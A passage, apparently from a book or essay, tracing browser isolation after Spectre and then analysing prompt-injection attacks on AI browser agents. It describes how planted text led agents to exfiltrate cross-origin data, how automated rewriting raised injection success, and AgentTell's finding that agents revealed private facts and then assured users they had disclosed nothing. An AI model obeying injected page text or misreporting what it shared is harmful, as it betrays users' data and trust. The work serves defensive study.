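Shared memory can also serve as a precise clock. One part of a program adds 1 to a shared number as fast as it can, while another part checks the number before and after reading an entry of `probe`. The difference shows how long the read took, even if the browser's official clocks are imprecise. Browser makers therefore switched the feature off after Spectre, although some sites had presumably begun to use it.

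Site Isolation alone did not make it safe to switch on again. Some browsers could not put frames from other sites in separate processes, and even Chrome still loaded other sites' images and scripts into a page's own process. Browser makers decided to restore the feature only to pages that keep other sites' private data out of that process. A page applies for this with two headers:

```
Cross-Origin-Opener-Policy: same-origin
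Cross-Origin-Embedder-Policy: require-corp
```

Suppose the video editor at `editor.example` sends both headers. The first, usually called COOP, cuts the page's connection to windows from other origins, so the browser can run the page in a separate process from them. The second, COEP, makes the browser refuse images, scripts and other files from another origin unless that origin's server allows their use through CORS or the `Cross-Origin-Resource-Policy` header. Frames need similar headers of their own.

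A page that meets these conditions gets `SharedArrayBuffer` and more precise clocks. Braun describes the arrangement as a way to "retrofit the web security model". Pages have been able to embed almost anything without permission since the 1990s, and browser makers could not have ended that for every page. But they could require permission for content embedded in pages that wanted these features, and leave other pages as they were.

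A page's owner cannot meet the conditions alone. If the video editor shows a map and advertisements from other companies, each company has to add headers to its files and frames. COOP can also break login or payment windows that need to send results back to the page that opened them.

Browser makers later added easier ways to isolate a page. One is a "credentialless" version of COEP, in which the browser fetches files from other origins without the user's cookies, and the other servers no longer have to agree. The reasoning resembles that behind the asterisk rule in CORS. A server that receives no cookies should reply only with what it would send to any stranger, so there is normally nothing private for a Spectre attack to steal.

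Google then introduced Document Isolation Policy, a header that lets a single page isolate itself without imposing the same demands on its frames or cutting its connections to other windows. Developers could test it from Chrome 132, and it was available in desktop Chrome by mid-2025. Chrome can offer this because it can now put the isolated page in its own process, so the browser does work that the page's owner and partners previously had to do.

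The easier routes seem to have caused little loss of protection, so I don't count them as erosion, unlike Chrome's two-minute allowance for cookies.

Credentialless loading uses a different method to keep private data out of the page's process, requesting cross-origin resources without cookies. Its main weakness is that a server on a private network may still send private data if it answers anyone who can reach it. Document Isolation Policy still requires a separate process.

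Google has since restricted access to private networks more generally. Since Chrome 142, released in 2025, a public website needs the user's permission before its scripts can contact devices such as a home router or printer. This partly reverses another exception to isolation, which let websites send requests anywhere and which attackers had used for CSRF against routers.

### Procedures for adding and removing features

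Browser makers now follow procedures that did not exist when Netscape added `document.domain`. The evidence that these slow erosion is uneven.

The evidence is strongest for usage counters. Chrome records the share of page views that use a feature, unless users have turned such reporting off. For `document.domain`, the counters showed which few sites mattered most, and use fell after Google contacted those sites and displayed warnings. The counters cannot show which of these steps caused the fall. They also miss a lot of business software, because companies rarely let Chrome report its use. The counts can also become a reason to keep an exception, since use on even 0.015% of page views was a reason to hesitate before removing it.

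The case for time-limited trials is mainly a plausible argument. In an origin trial, a site registers to use an unfinished feature on its real pages, and the permission expires after a set period. Google tested Document Isolation Policy this way. Developers have a reason not to rely on a feature that may disappear, and its designers can still change it. By contrast, browser makers shipped an early version of CORS before they had settled the design, and its header can still name only one origin. Chrome's "temporary" cookie allowance had no expiry date and has lasted more than six years. These cases make the argument more convincing, but neither shows whether a trial would have prevented the problem.

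Many newer features work only on secure pages, generally those that arrive over an encrypted connection. Braun's example is the service worker, a script that a site installs in the browser to run in the background on later visits. Without encryption, an attacker on a café's network could alter a page and install a script that stayed in the browser after the user left the café. The restriction clearly prevents that attack, but it does much less to prevent erosion, because a hostile site can use encryption as easily as an honest one and get the same features.

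Designers can also ask the Technical Architecture Group, a committee of the W3C, to review a proposal against its published design principles. Under these principles, users' needs come before those of website developers, and visiting a web page should be safe. The group reviewed the plan for `document.domain`, and Mozilla's representatives joined the discussion, which may have helped browser makers agree on a direction. But the committee can't stop a browser maker from shipping a feature, and the conditions that delayed this change came from Chrome's own reviewers. It is hard to tell whether the committee's reviews have prevented harmful exceptions, because designers can improve or abandon a proposal without leaving much of a record.

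Granting a feature only in return for isolation has somewhat better support. Developers wanted `SharedArrayBuffer` and found the conditions hard to meet, and similar pressure has weakened other rules. Browser makers responded with easier ways to isolate a page, and Chrome still requires isolation before a page can use the feature. This is only one case, and browser makers had an unusual advantage. They had already switched the feature off after Spectre, so they could set conditions before sites came to depend on it again.

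## Browser agents that read and act across sites

After Spectre, browser makers worked for years to keep one site's data out of memory that another site's scripts could reach. Browser agents read web pages and often click and type in the user's browser. They bring data from different sites back together in one context window, even when the browser has no flaw.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the dates of a trip in their webmail and post them on a hiking club's page. The agent opens the webmail, which brings the page's text into its context window, then types the dates into the club's comment box and submits them. The same-origin policy does not block this because it applies to scripts, and no script on the club's page has read anything from the webmail. The browser lets the agent copy text from one site to another, as people have always been able to do by hand.

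But an agent may follow a comment on the club's page that asks for the contents of the user's mailbox, which a person would ignore. If it does, it carries data between origins for whoever wrote the comment.

### Four data flows, and their likeness to XSS and CSRF

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026), by a security company that attacked several browser agents, sorts these movements of data into four classes:

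| What moves | Trail of Bits' label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text enters the context window | INJECTION | The agent reads a web page or a PDF |
| The user's private data enters the context window | CTX_IN | The agent opens the user's webmail |
| Something in the context window changes the user's browser or accounts | REV_CTX_IN | The agent logs the user in to a site |
| Something in the context window leaves in a request | CTX_OUT | The agent opens an address or fills in a form |

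An attacker can steal private data if a browser agent reads the attacker's text, fetches the data and sends it out, all in one session. Agents do each of these things in ordinary use, and the danger comes from combining them.

In one test, researchers planted instructions in a document that the user asked the agent to summarize. The agent opened another site where the user was logged in, read the user's name and sent it in a form the researchers could observe. Trail of Bits compares this to CSRF because the browser attached the user's cookies to a request that an outsider had prompted. The attack goes further than CSRF because the agent can also read the site's reply and pass it on.

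The usual CSRF defenses would probably not help much, because an agent can open a bank's real form and submit it with the secret token in place. `SameSite` cookies may not stop the agent either, since it opens the page much as the user would.

In another test, the researchers sent a user an Instagram direct message containing instructions. When the user asked the agent to summarize the message, it collected names of contacts or snippets of other messages and sent them out. As in XSS, one user exploited another user's access to the same site by sending text, so comparing origins would not have kept the message away from the data. A third attack made the agent open a link that silently logged the user in to the attacker's account. Barth, Jackson and Mitchell described this attack, called login CSRF, in 2008.

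Trail of Bits did not name the products, because their makers declined to coordinate the disclosure. Outsiders therefore cannot check which ones were vulnerable or whether their makers have fixed them.

One of the company's short-term remedies is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies. Like the credentialless loading that browser makers introduced after Spectre, this keeps private data out because requests are sent without the user's credentials. But an agent without the user's logins cannot check their email or change a booking, and tasks like these are much of the reason to use one.

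### What seven browser agents could read and do

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, named the seven products they tested in late January and early February 2026. One was OpenAI's Atlas browser, which they tested with and without Agent Mode, in which the agent operates the browser. They presented the results in April.

Their test pages named animals that a person called Alice likes. An outer page mentioned cats, and a frame inside it, loaded from a different domain, mentioned horses. If an agent answered that Alice likes horses, it had read the frame. When an agent did not do what the researchers asked, they tried at least three more times in new chats, because agents don't always behave the same way.

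| Agent | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types text when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Only through its memory of the chat | With permission, by switching to Agent Mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, since late January 2026 |
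| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

None of these agents compared origins to decide whether to read a frame. Some read both same-origin and cross-origin frames, and the rest read neither. Those that read neither were stricter than the same-origin policy, which lets a page read a frame from its own origin.

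Firefox enforces the restriction in software. When the user clicks a button to summarize a page, the browser writes a prompt that contains the outer page's text but leaves out the frames, so the model never receives them. It is less clear what keeps frame text out of responses in Atlas without Agent Mode. In early trials it sometimes included text from frames, and later it consistently did not, which suggests that the model may have received the text without using it. If so, an attacker might be able to write a prompt that makes the model reveal the text. That would not work on Firefox's summaries, because the browser never gives the model the frame text.

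All the agents saw pages as the logged-in user did. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could even read a password that the page displayed only as dots. Claude for Chrome, a browser extension with access to every site, could also run its own JavaScript inside any page or frame. But Anthropic blocks it entirely from some sensitive sites, such as banks.

When the study began, Chrome's agent could read pages and the frames in them but could not type. During the study, Google released a feature called Auto Browse, which let the agent enter text when the user asked. Typing gives an agent an easy way to pass on what it has read, so the feature supplied a missing part of a possible attack, although Chrome also limits which origins the agent may reach during a task. Google did not have to change the same-origin policy to add Auto Browse. JSONP similarly developed from existing permissions.

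### The data theft on ChatGPT Atlas

Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed that one site could use Atlas in Agent Mode to steal another site's data. They built a page containing a form, an instruction to the agent and a frame from a different origin. When the user asked for a summary, the agent included the frame's contents in it and typed it into the form. The form automatically submitted the summary to the page's server, which received data that the page's scripts could not have read.

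They also got the attack to work in the other direction, with a hostile frame stealing from the page around it. This version is more worrying in practice because many pages with private data show advertisements in frames, and a hostile advertisement could use the agent to steal from the page it appears on. When the attacker controls the outer page instead, there may be nothing worth stealing in its frames, because sites with private data often refuse to appear in other sites' frames and browsers often withhold cookies from frames.

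The researchers used a simplified injection on their own test pages. OpenAI declined their report because they had not shown a complete attack with a realistic injection. That is an understandable response to a bug report, but the researchers were studying what an attacker could do once an injection succeeded. They argue that in such a browser the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

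The researchers also found the other conditions for the attack in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, but those three agents refused to follow a test page's instructions even when the user asked them to do whatever the page specified. The researchers therefore demonstrated a theft on one product and the opportunity for one on three others. In all four products, a successful injection could also make the agent submit a form on another site. The researchers got Claude for Chrome to follow instructions in a frame and change the page containing the frame, but only after the user confirmed the action.

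An agent's memory can mix information from different sites without any injection. Near the end of the tests, Comet listed seven of Alice's favorite animals, which it had gathered from past chats and pages on different domains. If an agent recognizes a fake bank page as a fraud but later remembers the phone number on it without the warning, it may give the user the fraudster's number as the bank's.

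Microsoft gifts paid for part of the research, which found Microsoft's Edge among the less risky browsers. But the researchers published their test pages, so others can repeat the work. In their online summary, Roesner and Kohlbrenner single out Claude for Chrome for particular caution because it can run scripts. The University of Washington quotes Roesner on why the browsers were released early: "Companies are pushing out these browsers because they're under competitive pressure."

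### How often injected text moves data between sites

If the policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance, it matters how often that resistance fails. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOPBench, a set of tests to measure this.

In each run, the user first asks the agent to do a task that involves private data on one site, such as checking an order. The user then gives it a harmless task on a page from another origin, such as replying to a post. An attacker has planted text on the second page that tells the agent to write down particular data from the first. The researchers counted a violation only if the agent's text exactly matched the data the attacker wanted.

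The private data came from 10 categories of site, including banks, airlines, email and pharmacies. The researchers paired each category with each of five destinations, which imitated X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, for a total of 50 pairs. They tested three open-source browsers and two commercial ones, Comet and Atlas. Most of the pages were synthetic, to avoid exposing real people's data.

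In BrowserOS, an open-source browser, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the model, hand-written injections succeeded in 3% to 100% of runs, depending on the pair of source and destination sites. The lowest rate was for data going from a personnel system to Reddit. When the destination was Google Forms, the rate was 100% for nine of the ten sources and 81% for the other. Much of the difference is probably because an attacker who owns a form controls the whole page and filling in fields is already the agent's task, while on Reddit the attacker could only post text among other people's.

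The software around the model also mattered. GPT-5.4 leaked private data from a pharmacy to Reddit in 5% of runs in BrowserOS but 95% in SeeAct, an older research system. BrowserOS gives the model a standing warning about prompt injection, which may partly explain the difference.

Even the low rates are only somewhat reassuring, because attackers can improve their attacks through trial and error. In a second round, the researchers had another language model repeatedly rewrite the injected text, trying each version on the browser and keeping the best ones. This raised the rate at which personnel data went to Reddit from 3% to 49%. By contrast, an attacker gains nothing by repeatedly trying to make a browser treat two different origins as the same.

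The researchers had to test Comet and Atlas by hand, so they ran each pair only three times. Three runs are too few to judge any single pair, but across all pairs Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaked it in 92 of 150. The injections were written by hand, with no automated rewriting. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's attack on Atlas had lacked an injection that works while the user asks for something harmless, and these tests largely supply one.

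SOPBench measures how often an agent that reaches a page under attack leaks data it already has. It does not measure how often users encounter such pages, and developers have since released newer models. The synthetic pages do not seem to have made the attacks much easier, because BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 still leaked data in 40% to 98% of runs on saved copies of real pages.

A browser might instead look for injected text and keep the agent away from it. Wang and colleagues tried five detectors, and none had both few misses and few false alarms. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the attacked pages but flagged 44% of the harmless Google Forms. Users would soon ignore a warning that appeared on nearly half of ordinary forms.

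### Leaks without an attacker

Wang and colleagues also tested BrowserOS with no attacker. They put a private page, such as an insurance account, in a frame inside a page from another origin. The user asked the agent to summarize the whole page and write the summary in a text box on the outer page. The agent copied data from the frame into the box every time, with all three models and all nine pairs of sites in this test. The outer page's scripts could then read the data there.

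This 100% rate depends on the frame. When the agent visited the two sites one after the other, with no frame or injected text, the researchers saw no violations.

It is debatable whether the summaries should count as violations. The user asked for a summary of the whole page, and a person who typed one by hand would not be breaking the same-origin policy. Wang and colleagues exempt transfers that the user intends, such as sending a shipping address from a shop to a friend on Discord, but they count the summaries because the user did not explicitly ask to move data between origins. Their argument is reasonable because a frame often looks like part of the page around it, and the user may not realize that the outer page cannot already read the frame's contents.

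The number itself says little about how reliable the agent is. Almost any agent that can read frames and does what the user asks would score 100%, and a lower score would mean that it had left out part of the page. What the test does show is that a user can authorize a transfer between origins without knowing it. (SOPGuard, the researchers' proposed defense, asks the user before such a transfer.)

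The site that holds the data has even less control than the user. CORS and postMessage share a site's data only if that site has agreed, even if it did so carelessly. But a browser agent can read the insurance account because the user can, and the insurer may never learn that an agent was involved.

Agents can also reveal private facts without copying any text. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied what a website can infer from an agent's choices. In one example, the user asks the agent to look up their role in a trade union and later to register them for a community event. The user has told the agent not to reveal personal details to any website. The event's site lets people register through one of several organizations, including the union, or without one. Agents that had read the union's records still registered through the union in 90.3% of sessions.

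The study covered 9,760 sessions, using six models and 100 tasks. Agents that had learned a private fact chose the option that matched it in 61.1% of sessions, although every task also had a neutral option that worked equally well. In 18.1% of sessions, the agent had explicitly noted that it must not share the fact, but it still revealed the fact in 56.7% of those. In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent assured the user in its final message that it had disclosed nothing.

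Some of these choices could be coincidences, because an agent that knew nothing about the union might have made the same choice. To check for this, the researchers varied the private fact and ran other sessions in which the agent had not learned it. A person might also have registered through the union, thinking a member would want to. But the user had said not to reveal such things, and the agents usually missed that a click could reveal them.

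The work of Shahriar and colleagues therefore qualifies SOPBench's reassuring result. Wang and colleagues found no leaks between separate pages without an attacker, but they counted only exact copies of the data. In the union example, the second site's access log reveals the membership, and a check on the text that an agent types would not detect this.

### A browser bug that reaches the agent

All these attacks work on a browser with no bugs. An attacker who uses a bug to take over a page's process may be able to get around Site Isolation through the agent.

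Lee, Keum and colleagues, in *Site Isolation is Dead*, examined two open-source browsers with agents and seven Chrome extensions. These products generally run the agent in a more privileged process than the ones that display web pages, and the processes exchange messages so that the agent can read pages. The researchers assumed that an attacker had already taken over the process showing a hostile page. That process could then send the agent a forged request, which the agent would accept as the user's. The compromised process could also request stored data, such as the user's past chats. All nine products were vulnerable to the researchers' attacks.

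This attack is much harder than planting text on a page, because the attacker first needs a serious bug in the browser. But such bugs are fairly common. According to Lee and colleagues, from 2023 to 2025 Chrome had on average at least one bug every two months that let an attacker run code in a page's process. Google fixes these bugs, but Trail of Bits found that many browsers with agents run versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security updates.

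### Later attacks and the end of Atlas

Researchers kept finding ways past these agents' defenses after the spring of 2026. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in June that the security company LayerX had got several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, to bypass their guardrails. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents within ten days. One target was Claude for Chrome. These demonstrations show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed.

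According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026), researchers showed in September that a single malicious browser extension could take control of the AI features in five products based on Chromium. In some demonstrations, it reached the user's files. A hostile website cannot do this alone, because the extension must first be in the user's browser.

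OpenAI has withdrawn Atlas, the only browser on which Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated data theft. It was due to stop working on August 9, 2026, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that it no longer receives updates. OpenAI still lets agents work across sites. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, describes the closure as part of a cut in side projects, with the agent moving to a new ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI promotes that app for tasks that involve several tabs and logging in to accounts.

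OpenAI recommends its Chrome extension for tasks that need the user's existing logins and open tabs in Chrome, according to 9to5Mac. People who used Atlas can therefore still give an agent access to their logged-in accounts, now in the browser they may already use for everything else.

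## Origin rules designed for browser agents, and their exceptions

An agent in a logged-in browser can carry text from any of the user's accounts to any page it can open. Trail of Bits, Google and two research groups have each designed a rule to limit this. Most of these rules compare origins, as the same-origin policy does, but they differ in how much they let an agent do across sites.

Suppose a user wants to return a pair of boots. They ask the agent to find the order number in their email and enter it in the shop's return form. The webmail is at `https://mail.example`, the form is at `https://shop.example`, and the user is logged in to both. The order number is 48213.

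Suppose also that the shop displays customer reviews next to the form, and that an attacker wrote one telling the agent to post the latest message from the user's bank as a public reply. The agent saw that message in the inbox while looking for the order.

### Trail of Bits' one-origin rule

Under the rule that Trail of Bits proposes, the browser keeps a list of every origin whose pages the agent has loaded during a chat. Each attached file also goes on the list, as an origin of its own. The list determines what the agent may do next:

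| Origins read so far | Requests the agent may make |
|---|---|
| None | Any |
| One | Only to that origin |
| Two or more | None |

The rule stops all requests after a second origin because nobody can then determine which of the two influenced the model's output.

The agent cannot complete the return under this rule. It opens the webmail, which puts `https://mail.example` on the list, and finds the number. But the shop's form is on a different origin, so the browser blocks the request to open it. Starting with the form doesn't help, because the agent then can't open the webmail. The user could start a new chat, type in 48213 and have the agent fill in the form, but they would already have done the part they probably wanted help with.

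The attack fails as well, because the agent never has the bank's message and the review in the same chat.

Web search is hard to fit into such a rule. The results contain text from many sites, and the search terms can carry data out. Trail of Bits leaked data this way by adding rare words to the search terms, which the owner of a website could watch for in Google's search statistics. The company would therefore allow a search only if the agent has read nothing yet, and would count the results as several origins. The agent could then apparently describe the results to the user but not open any of them. It also could not compare prices on two airlines' sites, even though the prices are public, because the rule does not distinguish between public and private pages.

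Even this strict rule does little against attacks within one origin. In the Instagram attack that Trail of Bits demonstrated, the agent could send the stolen text through Instagram's own chat without contacting another site. A hostile email could similarly contain instructions for the agent to forward the user's other emails.

Trail of Bits lists the rule among long-term ideas that need more research and notes that it still allows useful work on a single site.

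### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google designed Agent Origin Sets on the assumption that the agent will need several sites. Parker (2025) announced the design on December 8, 2025, in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. For each task, Chrome keeps one set of origins that the agent may only read and another on which it may also click and type. Chrome does not show the model the contents of any frame from an origin in neither set.

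The model that plans the agent's steps can only propose new origins, and a gating function decides whether the task requires them. The gating function receives no web page content, so an attacker cannot influence it directly by planting text on a page. But when the agent tries to open a new site, the gating function is a language model that judges whether the site is relevant, and its answer is less predictable than a browser's comparison of two origins.

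For the return, the planning model proposes the webmail and the shop. Ideally, the gate would let the agent read `https://mail.example` and write to `https://shop.example`, so that it could copy the number from the webmail into the shop's site.

In practice the webmail probably has to be writable too. Finding an old message usually means typing in a search box or clicking on a result, and the agent can do neither on a read-only origin. Opening the search results by their address may not work either, because Chrome stops the agent from opening an address the model wrote unless that address is already publicly known, which prevents the agent from hiding private data in a new address. But once the webmail is writable, the sets no longer prevent the agent from sending mail. Chrome relies on other measures for that, such as trying to pause for the user's permission before the agent sends a message.

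The origin sets stop the agent from taking the bank's message to an unrelated site, a considerable improvement over an agent that can go anywhere. They do not stop the attack in the example, because the reply box is on the shop's origin, which has to be writable for the return. The agent may pass anything it has read to a writable origin.

Other parts of Chrome might still catch the attack. A classifier checks each page for injected instructions. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's request and can veto it. Like the gating function, it receives a description of the action but not the page. Both can make mistakes, and Parker describes the defenses as a whole as a way to make attacks difficult and costly.

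### SOPGuard's labels

SOPGuard, the defense that Wang and colleagues built into BrowserOS, follows the data instead of limiting the agent to certain sites. In the example it works like this:

1. The agent reads the email. SOPGuard stores the text with the label `https://mail.example`.
2. The agent picks out 48213. SOPGuard asks the model which stored texts the number came from, and gives the number their labels.
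3. The agent opens the return form, and SOPGuard labels its text `https://shop.example`.
4. The agent is about to type 48213 into the form. SOPGuard compares the number's label with the origin of the page. They differ, so it stops the agent and displays a pop-up that names both origins.
5. The user clicks "Approve", and the agent types the number.

If the agent combines several texts, for example in a summary, the result gets all their labels. The pop-up appears if any of those labels differs from the destination.

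To avoid needless warnings, SOPGuard has the model identify where each new text came from. A simpler system could instead label each text with every origin the agent has read so far. But once the agent had opened the webmail, everything it typed at the shop would carry the webmail's label, even a boot size copied from the shop's own page, and users would get a stream of warnings.

The model is usually good at this. Wang and colleagues had models derive results using pages from up to ten origins, then compared the models' labels with labels people chose. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955, where 1 means the labels were exactly right. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did somewhat worse.

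However, an attacker can also try to mislead the model about the labels. The hostile review could include a false statement that the reply's text comes entirely from the shop's page. If the model accepted this, the text would get only the shop's label and no pop-up would appear. Wang and colleagues tried such attacks in 100 test cases. Hand-written attacks hardly ever worked, and automatically refined ones raised the violation rate slightly, after many more attempts than an ordinary injection needs. The researchers acknowledge that better attacks may exist.

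### What a violation rate of zero means

In the main tests, SOPGuard reduced the rate of same-origin violations to 0.00, both with and without an attacker. Tasks took slightly longer, by 2.07% to 5.79%, for example 58.1 seconds instead of 54.9. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The extra calls to the model also cost money.

The count of zero violations excludes transfers that the user approves, because the researchers treat these as transfers the user made by hand. The result shows that SOPGuard interrupted every forbidden transfer in these tests. The researchers did not study how users respond to the pop-up, so the result doesn't show how often private data would stay private.

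The difference could be large. Without SOPGuard, injections on Google Forms almost always made BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 copy the data. With SOPGuard, if users approved half of the pop-ups for those injections, half of those runs would leak the data, but the violation rate would still be zero.

Users could easily approve the wrong transfer even if they read the pop-up. When the agent enters the order number, the pop-up warns that data is going from `https://mail.example` to `https://shop.example`. It names the same two origins when the agent is about to post the bank's message under the review, and Wang and colleagues do not say whether it also shows the text being sent. A user who has just asked the agent to send something from their email to the shop has good reason to click "Approve" both times.

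Trail of Bits considered a related safeguard, in which the user previews what the agent is about to read. The company expected people to accept long documents without reading them, which it called "security theater", but thought previews could work for shorter content. An order number is short enough to check at a glance, so SOPGuard would probably protect users better if it showed them what the agent was about to type.

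The check could also produce a lot of pop-ups, because it runs every time the agent types something. A form that asks for a name, a date and an order number might trigger three. A developer who gets complaints could add a button to always allow transfers from the webmail to the shop, but that would also let the bank's message through without a warning.

### ceLLMate's lists of actions

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents ceLLMate, a browser extension that limits what an agent can do on each site by intercepting the requests the browser sends to the site's server. Anything that changes the user's account eventually produces such a request, and these requests have fairly stable meanings. A rule about clicks would not work, because a click at the same point on the screen can open an email on one page and delete it on another.

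Someone has to tell the extension what each request means. The designers want websites to publish an "agent sitemap" for this purpose. In a simplified version of their format, the shop's sitemap might contain this entry:

```json
{
  "semantic_action": "SubmitReturn",
  "description": "Send a completed return form",
  "url": "https://shop.example/returns/new*",
  "method": "POST"
}
```

The shop also publishes policies that allow or deny these actions, sometimes under a condition. One of the paper's example policies for Amazon lets an agent place an order only if the total is at most $50. An agent could get around that by placing two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can also limit how many orders the agent places.

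When the user asks for the return, a language model chooses the sites and policies the task requires. Its only inputs are the user's request and the published policies, so text on a web page cannot influence it. For this task, it should choose a policy for reading mail and one for submitting a return. The user confirms the selection, which then stays fixed until the user changes it. The agent can then search the mailbox but not send mail. Chrome's two sets cannot make this distinction, which is why Meng and colleagues call them "coarse".

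The attack in the example fails if the shop has listed replies to reviews as a separate action, because posting a reply sends a different request from submitting a return, and nobody approved that request. But ceLLMate does not track data or examine what the agent writes. A review could still make the agent paste the bank's message into the return form, where the shop's employees might read it. On a site where the approved task is to post a public comment, the agent could publish the message.

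Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate on tasks such as commenting on a bug report on GitLab, a site where programmers share code. They assumed the worst case, in which the agent attempts the attack, and ran scripts that directly attempted 12 attacks, including deleting a project and creating an access token for the attacker. ceLLMate blocked all 12, which confirms that the enforcement works. However, each attack required an action that the policy prohibited, so the test does not cover the misuse of permitted actions. A series of page visits took 7.25% to 15% longer with ceLLMate, depending on the length of the sitemap.

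Three leading models also selected policies fairly reliably, choosing exactly the right ones for at least 94% of tasks in each of three categories (shopping, travel and software). Some errors gave the agent more access than it needed, but the user can correct these in the confirmation dialog if they notice them. This dialog has an advantage over SOPGuard's pop-ups because it appears once, before the agent has read anything hostile.

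ceLLMate has exceptions of its own. A page often needs images and other files from further domains, so each site supplies an allowlist of them. The paper's list for Amazon includes every subdomain of `amazon-adsystem.com`, which serves advertisements. Similar domain lists in Content Security Policy were often easy to bypass.

Websites would also have to write sitemaps and update them whenever the relevant requests change. Meng and colleagues wrote one for GitLab by hand, with 51 entries. They argue that developers already maintain comparable files, such as Content Security Policies, but the majority of popular sites still have no such policy. Volunteers or employers could write sitemaps for sites that don't, as volunteers already write ad-blocking lists.

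Actions missing from a sitemap get no more protection than they have today. Under CORS, by contrast, sites that did nothing stayed protected.

### What each rule allows at the shop

| Rule | Can the agent complete the return? | What the rule has to permit | Could the agent post the bank's message as a reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits' rule | No | Nothing between sites | No |
| Agent Origin Sets | Yes | Passing anything the agent has read to the shop | Yes, unless another of Chrome's defenses stops it |
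| SOPGuard | Yes, if the user approves | Any text that the user approves | Yes, if the user approves |
| ceLLMate | Yes, if the user confirms the policies | Reading mail and submitting a return, with any contents | No, if the shop's sitemap covers replies |

The rules that permit the return also differ in who controls the exception. In Chrome, Google's software makes most of the decisions. SOPGuard leaves them to the user, and ceLLMate divides them between the user and the websites. The webmail provider, whose pages hold the private data, takes part in the decisions only in ceLLMate.

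### What Google has released

Chrome's agent is the only one of these designs that has been widely released, and its first version was weaker than the full design. Parker wrote that it "just tracks the read-writeable set". Google would then tune the system "to reduce unnecessary friction while improving security". Google released the agent as auto browse on January 28, 2026. In Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026), a Google director suggested using it to compare prices on airline and hotel sites.

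Without a readable set, Chrome can limit where the agent acts but has no list for deciding which frames to hide from it. This is consistent with Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests from about that time, in which Chrome's agent read frames from other origins.

Much of the code is public. In Chromium (2025), the component that runs the agent makes these checks when the agent is about to move to another page:

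1. It looks for the address in the employer's rules, if there are any, and then in a built-in list. Either can allow or block the move outright.
2. If the new page has the same origin as the current one, the agent may continue.
3. If the destination is on a list of sensitive sites, the user has to confirm the move, unless they already confirmed that origin earlier in the task.
4. If the agent already has permission for the origin, it may continue.
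5. Any other origin is new to the task. Depending on the settings, Chrome asks Google's server about it, asks the user, or lets the agent continue without asking.

Chromium's built-in settings are strict about sensitive sites but not about other new ones:

| Setting | Built-in value |
|---|---|
| Check moves between origins | On |
| Ask the user before a sensitive site | On |
| Confirm moves to other new origins | Off |
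| Let the agent's own tool requests add permitted origins | On |
| Treat all the origins of a site as one when checking new destinations | Off |

With these values, this part of the code would let the agent go from the webmail to an unknown site run by an attacker, as long as that site was not on a list.

That does not show what happens on users' computers, because Google can change such settings remotely for some or all users. The 2025 copyright notice in the files does not date this version, so the values may have changed. Google's server may also have checked a destination before telling the agent to go there. A comment in Chromium refers to origins that need no confirmation because they have already been evaluated, which would explain why the agent's own requests can add permitted origins.

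If so, the decision about relevance is made where outsiders cannot inspect it. Parker had said that people could audit the design "within the client", meaning in the browser. They can currently audit the order of the checks, but not how strictly Google applies the most important one.

Some of the code would make the rule stricter. Chrome can hide frames from other sites in the screenshots it gives the model, but this is part of a screenshot method that is off by default. Comments in Chromium also describe a trial mode in which Chrome checks each new origin with the server and records the answer, but lets the agent continue whatever the answer is. Google could use this mode to learn how many tasks a stricter rule would break, much as it used usage counters before turning off `document.domain`.

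The switch for treating a whole site as one origin would loosen the rule. With it on, permission to visit one subdomain would cover the others, although sensitive sites would still need separate confirmation. In Barth's university example, an agent allowed to visit a student's page could then move to the grades server without a new check. Grouping subdomains this way also caused problems with cookies and `document.domain`.

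Google described the system again in August 2026. In *Future Mode Part 2*, written for business customers, Berschadski (2026) said that Chrome limits the agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task". Berschadski does not mention separate sets of readable and writable origins, so it is unclear whether Google has added the missing set. Meanwhile, the agent's uses have grown. Google had just connected Chrome to Gemini Spark, another of its AI products, and Berschadski suggested that companies let the agent log in to several billing sites and reconcile the invoices.

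This is not yet clear evidence of erosion. Google never enforced the full design, so it has not weakened it, and nothing public shows that the released version has become looser. This is closer to what happened with the 1997 cookie standard, which prohibited third-party cookies by default while the main browsers allowed them. Google can more easily bring its browser into line with the design, because it controls both and can add the readable set in an update. But the longer it waits, the more people will rely on tasks that a stricter rule might break.

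### The designers' case for exceptions

Parker argues against a stricter rule on the grounds that agents by their nature "must operate across websites." Parker's example is an agent that collects a recipe's ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. For much the same reason, Wang and colleagues chose to ask the user about transfers instead of blocking them, since users want some of them.

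This is a strong argument against applying the one-origin rule to every task. If the agent could not return a pair of boots, many users would switch to a product without the rule, and the rule would no longer protect them. The rule would still suit tasks that involve a single page, such as summarizing an article. A browser could apply it until the user asked for something that needs a second site.

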